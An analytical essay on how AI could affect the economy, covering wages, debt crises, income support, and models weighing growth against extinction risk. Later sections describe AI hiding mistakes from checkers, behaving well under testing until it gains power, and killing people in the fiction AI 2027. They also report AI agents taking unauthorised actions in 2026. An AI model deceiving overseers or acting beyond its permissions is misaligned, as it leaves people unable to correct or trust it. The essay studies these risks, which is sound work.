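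The same accounting undermines the essay's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among consumers. GDP counts goods and services that someone buys, plus those that companies add to their inventories. If nobody bought the extra output, companies would soon stop producing it. This eventually happens in the scenario, where output has shrunk for two quarters by mid-2027. By then, the problem is an ordinary shortage of demand in an economy that could produce much more.

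Flight argues that such a shortage would require workers' incomes to collapse completely and the owners of capital to spend nothing. These conditions are stricter than necessary, because a modest fall in spending can cause a recession. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn, while owners spend or invest 70 cents within the year. If 10% of national income moved from workers to owners, spending would fall by 2% of national income before any knock-on effects. That could be enough to cause a recession.

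Lower interest rates would offset part of the fall in demand. In the scenario, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt drops from 4.3% to 3.2%, which would normally make mortgages cheaper and encourage companies to build. But this effect may be too weak or too slow to stop the loop.

Falling prices are another. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers do best when machines far outperform them. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person destroys the job without making the product much cheaper. When machines took over farming, however, cheaper food left people with more money for other things, which other workers produced. Real income per US worker is now about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century.

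CitriniResearch's example is close to this bad case. The company in the example cuts its combined spending on staff and AI from $105 million to $90 million, or 14%, so its customers gain little even if it passes on all the savings. The years just after AI becomes cheap enough to replace office workers might therefore be harder for workers than later years, when the same AI costs a tenth as much.

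The loop also needs money to pay for new AI. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that part of this money may come from workers' savings. Fast automation could therefore slow itself down by reducing the incomes those savings come from. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough to pay for further automation without workers' savings. In its model, automation can strengthen breakaway even when it reduces total output, because it moves income towards those owners. This result is theoretical, but it gives some support to CitriniResearch's claim that companies could keep buying AI in a shrinking economy.

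### The race between automation and investment

Whether people who lose office jobs can find other well-paid work depends on what happens to wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes the path of wages as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital (machines, buildings and computers).

In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which makes their labour less scarce. Investment in machines for the automated tasks increases the need for people on the others, so wages rise if investment keeps up with automation and fall if it doesn't.

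Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise along with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with some always left for people | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

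In the long run, wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, machines eventually reach it, and wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work, however much society saves and invests. With Korinek and Suh's settings, wages end up 64% below where they started. If there is no limit, and enough complex tasks always remain, wages can rise forever.

Remote-capable AI is most like the bout of automation. Korinek and Suh's starting point has machines doing 61% of all tasks. Suppose AI then took over 34% of the tasks people still do, which is Barnett's estimate of the remote share. Their production formula gives these results:

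| Capital stock | Average wage | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 31% lower | 26% higher |
| 36% larger | Same as before | 52% higher |
| 2.5 times as large | 81% higher | About twice as high |

So the same technology could cut wages by almost a third or nearly double them, depending on how much society has invested by then. If AI took over these tasks all at once and the capital stock grew by 5% a year, wages would take a little over six years to recover. If AI took over the tasks over ten years, with the same growth in capital, wages would end the decade about 20% higher than they started.

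A drop in average wages of almost a third would be a disaster for anyone with a large mortgage, even if it lasted only a few years. But the calculation assumes that everyone earns the same and can move instantly to any remaining task. In practice, accountants would probably lose more than the average, and nurses might gain. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises wages outside cognitive occupations. CitriniResearch instead assumes that former office workers crowd into service jobs and push down wages there too. In its scenario, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver.

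### Where the 18% growth rate comes from

Output grows at about 2% a year in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual case and 18% a year in both AGI cases once machines can do everything. The second figure often appears in comparisons of growth forecasts, but it follows from a few assumptions in a short formula:

growth = (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η

- A is the annual output from one unit of capital, here 0.5.
- ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future, 4% a year.
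- δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year, 10%.
- η (eta) measures people's reluctance to consume less now in order to consume more later, here 2.

This gives (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 18%.

The 18% growth figure depends as much on a large rise in saving as on automation. To sustain that rate, society would have to save and invest 56% of its output. At the world's current saving rate of about 27%, the same model gives growth of only 3.5% a year, even with every task automated, because most investment would only replace worn-out capital. People might save much more if investment became so profitable, especially if most income went to wealthy owners. Technological progress, which the calculation holds constant, would also add to growth.

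### The cost of computing as a ceiling on wages

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a different conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do every kind of work, if necessary by controlling machines, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, an employer never has to pay a person more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

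Suppose AI needs 20 hours of chip time to do what an accountant does in an hour, and a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. The accountant's wage then can't stay above $40 an hour, because her employer would use AI instead. If better software cut the chip time to 5 hours, the wage ceiling would fall to $10. If a rush to automate then doubled chip rents, the ceiling would rise to $20.

Flight points out that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than companies use today. The extra demand would push up its price, and companies would keep their workers wherever computing cost more than labour. He is right, and a shortage of chips could save many jobs. But it protects an accountant only while her pay stays below the ceiling, so she may keep her job and still be unable to afford her mortgage.

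Restrepo doesn't expect wages to fall to zero. In the long run, AI would still need some minimum amount of computing power to do each job, and that computing power would always have other valuable uses. People could therefore still earn something by doing the job themselves and freeing it up. They might also keep doing what he calls supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, which the economy can grow without. Wages for that work would also stay below the cost of the computing power needed to do it, because otherwise it would be worth automating.

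The labour share falls towards zero, however, because income from computing keeps growing while wages level off. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 of national income today, and total wages never change. If all other income grew by 18% a year, the labour share would fall from 60% to about 5% in twenty years, although nobody's pay had been cut. A collapse in the labour share therefore means greater inequality, but only a collapse in wages would leave people unable to pay their debts.

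Restrepo shows that total wages would be higher than before AI. If they were not, workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and, using only their labour, produce and earn what they did before. Wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because it treats capital differently. Workers there would also need machines and buildings to recreate the old economy, and these now earn more in automated production.

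Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the AI-free zone has to compete for other scarce resources. A real zone would need land, energy and equipment, which could be in short supply for the first decade or two, so his guarantee looks fragile for that period. The guarantee also covers only the total, so some people's wages could fall a long way while others' rose.

How suddenly wages fell would depend on what was limiting automation. If AI could already do the work but chips were scarce, Restrepo finds that wages would change gradually as companies first automated the tasks that were cheapest to automate. If chips were plentiful and companies were waiting for better AI, each advance could abruptly reduce the income of people whose tasks it took over. By this reasoning, a shortage of chips when AI first becomes able to do any remote job would slow growth but make a financial crisis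 less likely.

Output has grown without wages before. In Britain, output per person rose in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described it at the time. Lichtenberg reports Allen's view that Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. Such a slow change can cause a lot of resentment, but it gives lenders years to adjust. The crisis in the scenario requires incomes to fall faster than people can pay off or renegotiate their debts.

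### From lost incomes to bad loans

The first large defaults in the scenario are in private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. CitriniResearch puts this market at over $2.5 trillion in 2026 and says many of the loans paid for buyouts of software companies. Its main example is Zendesk, which makes customer-service software. Investors bought the company in 2022 for $10.2 billion, borrowing $5 billion from lenders who assumed its customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In the scenario, AI agents take over customer service, the subscriptions end, and by September 2027 the loan is worth 58 cents on the dollar, a loss of $2.1 billion for the lenders.

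Losses of this kind would probably not be enough to cause a general crisis. In the scenario, large private credit managers say that software makes up 7 to 13% of their assets. If software loans made up 13% of the whole private credit market, and all lost as much as Zendesk's, the total loss would be about $140 billion, or 5.5% of the market. That would hurt, but investors in these funds usually can't withdraw their money at short notice, so nothing like a bank run would follow.

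In CitriniResearch's scenario, these losses lead to a crash through life insurers. Some large fund managers own life insurers and invest policyholders' savings in private credit. When the loans fail, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against them, so the insurers must raise money or sell assets in a falling market. Many insurers have also passed some of the risk to affiliated companies in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, so nobody can tell who will bear the losses.

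Private credit does lack transparency. Phenomenal World's *Finance in the Dark* (2026) reports that when First Brands, an American maker of car parts, got into trouble with its debts in October 2025, several financial institutions discovered that they had lent it more through private credit funds than they thought. This supports the idea that losses could turn up in unexpected places, but one company's troubles are weak evidence of how large those losses would be.

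Mortgages matter more because Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes. Unlike many borrowers in 2008, who could never afford their loans, those in the scenario have excellent credit records and made down payments of 20%. They then lose the salaries on which the bank based its decision to lend. If a household's income halves, a mortgage payment that took a quarter of its income now takes half.

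The down payment gives the lender considerable protection. Suppose a family buys a $500,000 house with a $400,000 loan. An 11% fall in prices, as in San Francisco in the scenario, would reduce the house's value to $445,000. If the family could no longer pay, it could sell the house and repay the bank, though selling costs would use up much of the remaining $45,000. The bank would lose money only once prices had fallen by nearly 20%. That could happen in a city where thousands of professionals have to sell at once, but is much less likely across the whole country.

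Even in the essay's story, the last step, a full mortgage crisis, is still only a fear in June 2028. Delinquencies are rising in a few cities with many technology and finance workers, but remain far below their 2008 level.

Falling prices, a standard reply to the scenario, could make mortgages harder to repay because the debt is fixed in dollars. If wages and prices both fell by 10%, a family would have to work about 11% more hours to pay off the same debt. Central banks try to prevent a general fall in prices, and they could let AI services become cheaper while other prices rose. But this would not help a borrower whose salary had halved.

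### Losses on AI investment

AI could also cause a financial crisis by disappointing its investors. Bloomberg attributes earlier falls in AI-related shares to cheaper Chinese competition and fears of an investment bubble. Some of this risk would remain even if the technology succeeded and AI could do any remote job.

Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns while it is scarce. Once enough has been built, which could take a long time, they expect it to earn no more than other kinds of capital. A company that borrowed to build a data centre when chips rented for $2 an hour would lose half its revenue if the price fell to $1, but it would still owe the same debt. Lower computing prices would benefit almost everyone else, including the companies renting the chips. As with the mortgages, the danger comes from debts that borrowers took on when they expected a higher income.

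The two kinds of crisis could partly offset each other. Slow progress in AI would hurt the owners of data centres but protect office workers' salaries, and rapid progress would do the reverse. Both crises could also happen at once, for instance if competition pushed the price of AI so low that AI companies couldn't repay their lenders and employers could afford to replace most office workers.

### Income support

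Governments can interrupt the loop by giving money to people who lose their jobs. By Erdil's figures, jobs that people could do remotely pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the US. If AI eliminated a tenth of that income and the government replaced half of the loss, it would spend about $370 billion a year, or 1.4% of GDP. If AI eliminated all of it, replacing half would cost $3.7 trillion a year, or 14% of GDP. If GDP also rose by half, as in the lower version of Barnett's estimate, that would be less than a third of the extra output.

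A government that depends on taxing wages would lose revenue just as its spending rose, so it would have to raise the money by taxing profits, computing power or consumption instead. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it. In the short run, a government could also borrow, which would be easier if interest rates fell, as they do in the scenario.

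Getting help to people quickly enough is harder than paying for it. Existing unemployment benefits start quickly, but in the US they usually last about six months and replace only a small part of a high salary. They would cover a former product manager's food but not the payments on an expensive house. A new tax and a new benefit might take years to pass, while people in the scenario exhaust their savings within two or three quarters. A temporary right to pause mortgage payments might do more to prevent a credit crisis, although lenders would need help during the pause.

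AI Frontiers gives an example of what can happen when people have neither support nor other work. In 1830, English farm labourers rioted, destroyed machines and burned buildings after threshing machines took away one of their main sources of winter income. Areas with more alternative jobs had few riots, if any. The labourers had no vote, and many had recently lost access to common land, so they had little hope of getting help otherwise. Modern office workers have far more political influence, at least as long as governments still depend on their votes and taxes.

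Concentrated share ownership makes lost demand harder to replace, both economically and politically. If most households owned shares in AI companies, higher profits would replace some of their lost wages without government action. But the wealthiest households own most of the shares, and they tend to spend a smaller part of any extra income, so more of the demand would have to come from investment or public spending.

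Some of the owners would also be in other countries. In the scenario, India's software companies, which export more than $200 billion of services a year, lose contracts to AI agents. The rupee falls by 18% in four months, and by early 2028 India is in preliminary talks with the International Monetary Fund. The US government could pay for income support by taxing the AI companies that had taken over the work. India's government would also need money for income support, but it would have trouble taxing those companies' profits because most of them would be in California.

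## Growth with a risk of extinction or lost control: the Dallas Fed scenarios and Jones's model

Countries recover from financial crises, even severe ones. Nobody would recover from human extinction, and people who lost control of their society to AI might never get it back. In June 2025 two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas drew extinction on the same chart as ordinary economic growth. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plotted US GDP per person since 1870 and continued the line to 2050 in four ways:

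| Scenario | What it assumes | GDP per person in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth as before | 1.9% a year, the average since 1870 | 1.6 times the 2024 level |
| Modest boost from AI | An extra 0.3 points a year for ten years | 1.7 times |
| Benign singularity | Machines become able to produce everything, and scarcity ends | No limit |
| Extinction | Machines surpass people, turn malevolent and wipe them out | Zero |

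The first two multiples follow from the growth rates. The extra 0.3 percentage points is the low end of Goldman Sachs's range and would leave the average American a few thousand dollars a year better off in 2050. Wynne and Derr consider this scenario more reasonable than either extreme. The singularity and extinction lines are not based on a model, and Wynne and Derr call them hypothetical.

They also give neither extreme a numerical probability, writing only that there is little empirical evidence to justify putting much weight on either. That is true, but extinction could never show up in past growth data, so 150 years of steady growth is very weak evidence against it, though better evidence against a singularity.

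### How a boom could end in catastrophe

The economy could follow the chart's singularity line for several years and then drop to zero, even though the chart shows the scenarios as separate lines. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, argues that the AI most likely to raise living standards enormously is also the most likely to be dangerous. A system able to run companies and design weapons might both speed up growth a lot and overpower people, while one too weak to do a scientist's job can't speed up growth much and probably can't overpower anyone. Greater confidence in explosive growth is therefore probably a reason to worry more about catastrophe.

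This could happen, for example, if an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing out its goals. The AI may therefore learn behaviour that scores well in training but has bad results elsewhere, such as hiding mistakes from whoever is checking.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes two ways this problem could end. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research, and progress becomes too fast for its staff to follow. They then find evidence that their best model is pursuing its own goals. In one ending, the company carries on because it fears a Chinese rival. Its AI advises the government and directs the building of a huge robot economy, and output soars. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills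 almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company slows down and switches to systems that its staff can understand better. People survive, but a handful of them hold enormous power.

The story requires many things to go wrong in the right order, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps can understate its likelihood. Six independent steps, each with a 70% chance, would have a 12% chance of all happening. The steps in this story are linked, since staff who miss one deception will probably miss the next, and other sequences could lead to the same outcome.

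Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, that organisations would not give a system control over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work. This is a fairly good description of how hospitals and airlines behave. But a system that could tell when people were testing it might behave well until it had real power, and a company racing its competitors might skip some of the tests.

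If AI could do only remote jobs, it would depend on people to run power stations and make chips, so killing everyone would put an end to the AI too. The AI in *AI 2027* waits for robots for this reason. How quickly robots follow therefore matters for safety as well as growth. Depending on people gives an AI that plans carefully a reason to keep them alive, but it doesn't protect them from an AI that miscalculates, an AI that takes control and keeps them working, or a person who uses AI to make a weapon.

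### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control even if no AI tries to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, 2025) argues that states and companies serve people's interests largely because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People who are badly treated can strike, resign, emigrate or refuse an order.

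If AI does work better and more cheaply than people, every organisation has a reason to replace its people, and one that refuses may lose out to its rivals. People then have less bargaining power. Wealth moves to organisations run largely by AI, and those organisations gain more influence over the laws that might have protected everyone else. Eventually people might be unable to reverse this, and might even lose the resources they need to live.

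Oil states are a partial parallel, because a government funded by oil can neglect its taxpayers. Yet Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Retired people are perhaps a better counterexample. They do no paid work, but in rich democracies they receive pensions and health care because they vote and own property. Someone who accepts Kulveit's argument would reply that votes and property rights depend on a state that needs its citizens, and that pensioners have always lived among workers who expected to retire one day. There is no known case of a country where hardly anyone's work was needed, so both comparisons are limited.

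Another objection is that if AI systems did what their users wanted, people could use them to notice the danger and organise against it. This seems a good answer to accidental drift, but it is less convincing where every government or company can see the danger and would lose by acting alone.

If AI did only remote work, people would still do more than half of the economy's work, measured by wages, and would physically control ports, power stations and most of the army, so a general strike would still be effective. But desk workers include many of the people who keep power in check, such as civil servants, judges, auditors and journalists. A ruler whose officials were all AI systems would have less reason to fear resignations and leaks.

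People could similarly lose control inside companies. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of doing the task, but the cost of checking depends on human time. As the gap widens, each company can profit by using unchecked work while other people bear part of the risk. Companies also stop hiring beginners, so fewer people gain the experience to check work well later. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows explosively while people control less and less of it.

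Catalini and colleagues argue that remote-capable AI would be a flawed checker because AI checkers tend to share the blind spots of the AI they are checking. Shared blind spots matter most when the checker has to judge whether the AI has the right goals. The argument is theoretical, and it applies to some work more than others. A company can easily test a piece of software, but it might take years to discover that a business strategy was bad.

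### How much extinction risk growth would be worth

Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He published the model in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, and the figures here come from the 2023 working paper. The answer depends mainly on how much people value extra consumption once they are already rich. He uses a standard utility function, which converts consumption into well-being:

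u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

- c is consumption per person, set at 1 today.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes u(c) = ū + ln c.
- ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero.

Jones sets ū using the value Americans place on their lives. A typical figure for a 40-year-old is $10 million, or about $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This makes today's well-being 6 on the model's scale, and the formula gives the rest:

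| Consumption per person | Well-being, γ = 1 | Well-being, γ = 2 | Well-being, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 | just under 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 2, a person who consumes ten times today's average benefits a hundredth as much from an extra dollar as an average person does. Even unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now. People who die would still lose everything, so richer people have more to lose and less to gain by risking death for higher consumption.

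Jones first supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, a deliberately generous assumption, and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, a figure he says is made up. Society should then keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (10% ÷ 1%). If γ is 1, it should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

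If the annual risk is 2%, society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not start at all, whichever of these values γ has. Nobody can measure this risk, yet a difference of one percentage point in it changes the model's recommendation from a 55-fold boom to no AI.

His second model treats extinction as a single risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once. The highest risk worth taking is:

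| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption raises well-being from 6 to 7, so if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, a risk of up to one in seven, or 14.3%, is worth taking. But people would get richer without AI too. At 2% growth, this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

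### Why longer lives change the answer

Longer lives greatly increase the acceptable risk of extinction because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't become less valuable as people get more of them. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. After discounting, the average person then has the equivalent of 67 years ahead instead of 50. That gain would justify an extinction risk of about 25%, even with no extra growth.

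Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it if AI does. Without longer lives, a society that cares a great deal about later generations should accept almost no risk, because it would be putting all of them at risk. If AI does extend lives, every later generation benefits as well, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk exceeds 90%. That figure is so high partly because the example holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

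In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. With γ at 2, Jones's cutoff is 4.9% without longer lives and 29% with them. A 10% risk is therefore worth taking in his model only if AI brings medical advances that lengthen lives, as well as faster GDP growth. But the 10% is a rough guess by those who chose to respond, and it combines extinction with outcomes in which people survive.

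The model leaves out several things that would make a society more cautious. Jones notes that it treats the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, though many people would consider the second much worse. It also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the income went to the owners of AI, who are already rich, the same growth would add less to total well-being, while the risk would still fall on everybody. And medical AI might extend lives without the more dangerous systems, in which case the longer lives shouldn't count as a benefit of those systems.

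The model's biggest omission is probably the option to delay. Jones compares using AI now with never using it, although he accepts that waiting may be better if the risk can fall. Based on his figures, with γ at 2, 10% growth and lives twice as long, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.5%. That should be easy to achieve if safety research is making progress, but a year in which nobody learns anything useful would only delay the cures. Houlden's extension of the model, also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause. A correction to its code in 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

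### What interest rates imply about investors' beliefs

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected either explosive growth or extinction, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should already be higher. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save for then, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

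In its simplest form, the relationship is:

r = ρ + d + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, d is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ has the same meaning as in Jones's model. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and γ at 1. With no risk of extinction, growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Growth of 1% with a 10% annual chance of extinction would give 12%.

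They also find that the relationship holds in ordinary times. In data from inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts covering 89 countries, real rates tend to be higher where expected growth is higher. But these differences are a few percentage points, and no investor in the data had reason to expect growth of 30%.

Actual rates are far below 31%. The 30-year inflation-linked US government bond yielded 3.19% on 23 November 2026, and the ten-year bond 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). With Chow and colleagues' settings and no extinction risk, a rate of 3.19% implies growth of about 2.2% a year, which is ordinary.

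Still, rates have risen a long way. Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* gives a low of −0.44% in November 2021. The 30-year real rate was 1.6% in May 2023, when *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treated low rates as evidence that AGI was not close. In the original forum post about their test, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had allowed that markets might instead be badly underestimating how soon advanced AI would arrive.

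The rise might have nothing to do with AI. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes most of the increase in 2026 to an inflation shock. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, and that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December. The ten-year real rate was higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, when there was no prospect of AI doing everyone's job.

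Low rates are also weaker evidence against transformative AI than the 31% figure suggests, because that figure assumes investors are certain. Suppose they see a 25% chance that within 30 years AI will either kill everyone or make them so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years then loses about a quarter of its value, which raises its annual yield by only one percentage point. A 50% chance raises it by a little over two. Investors raising their estimate from zero to more than a third could explain the whole rise in yields since May 2023, but the inflation shock could explain it equally well.

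The theory has several exceptions, most of which Chow and colleagues discuss. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Rates might not respond to a boom if people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, or if new products keep extra money worth having. Inequality could also lower rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In models of this kind, the gains go to people who own shares, and the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer.

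The best direct evidence on how markets react to AI goes against the simple version of the test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

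In the simple model, this means that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity, which would be an odd reaction. Andrews and Farboodi suggest other explanations, including that wealthy owners of AI shares save more of their gains, or that AI improves the government's finances, making its bonds safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously but that the data can't show which explanation is right.

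Bond prices might one day show that investors expect either an economic boom or extinction. But even if the test worked perfectly, it would not show which one they expect, since both expectations raise interest rates.

### The pauses of 2026

Jones's model assumes that society can choose when to stop using AI. AI agents took unauthorised actions several times in 2026, and some developers then slowed down. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks over the summer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

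Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

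These events are good evidence against the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible, but much weaker evidence that developers would accept a long one. The pauses lasted weeks, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. Coordinating the pace would require rivals, and probably governments, to agree, and a company that expected to lose its lead by pausing might not pause.

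The pauses are also weak evidence about the odds of catastrophe. It is encouraging that developers stopped because they noticed a problem, but the problem had already occurred. An AI that hid its goals as effectively as the one in *AI 2027* might give them no reason to stop until it was too late. Gradual disempowerment might never produce an incident, because each step would look like an ordinary way to save money.
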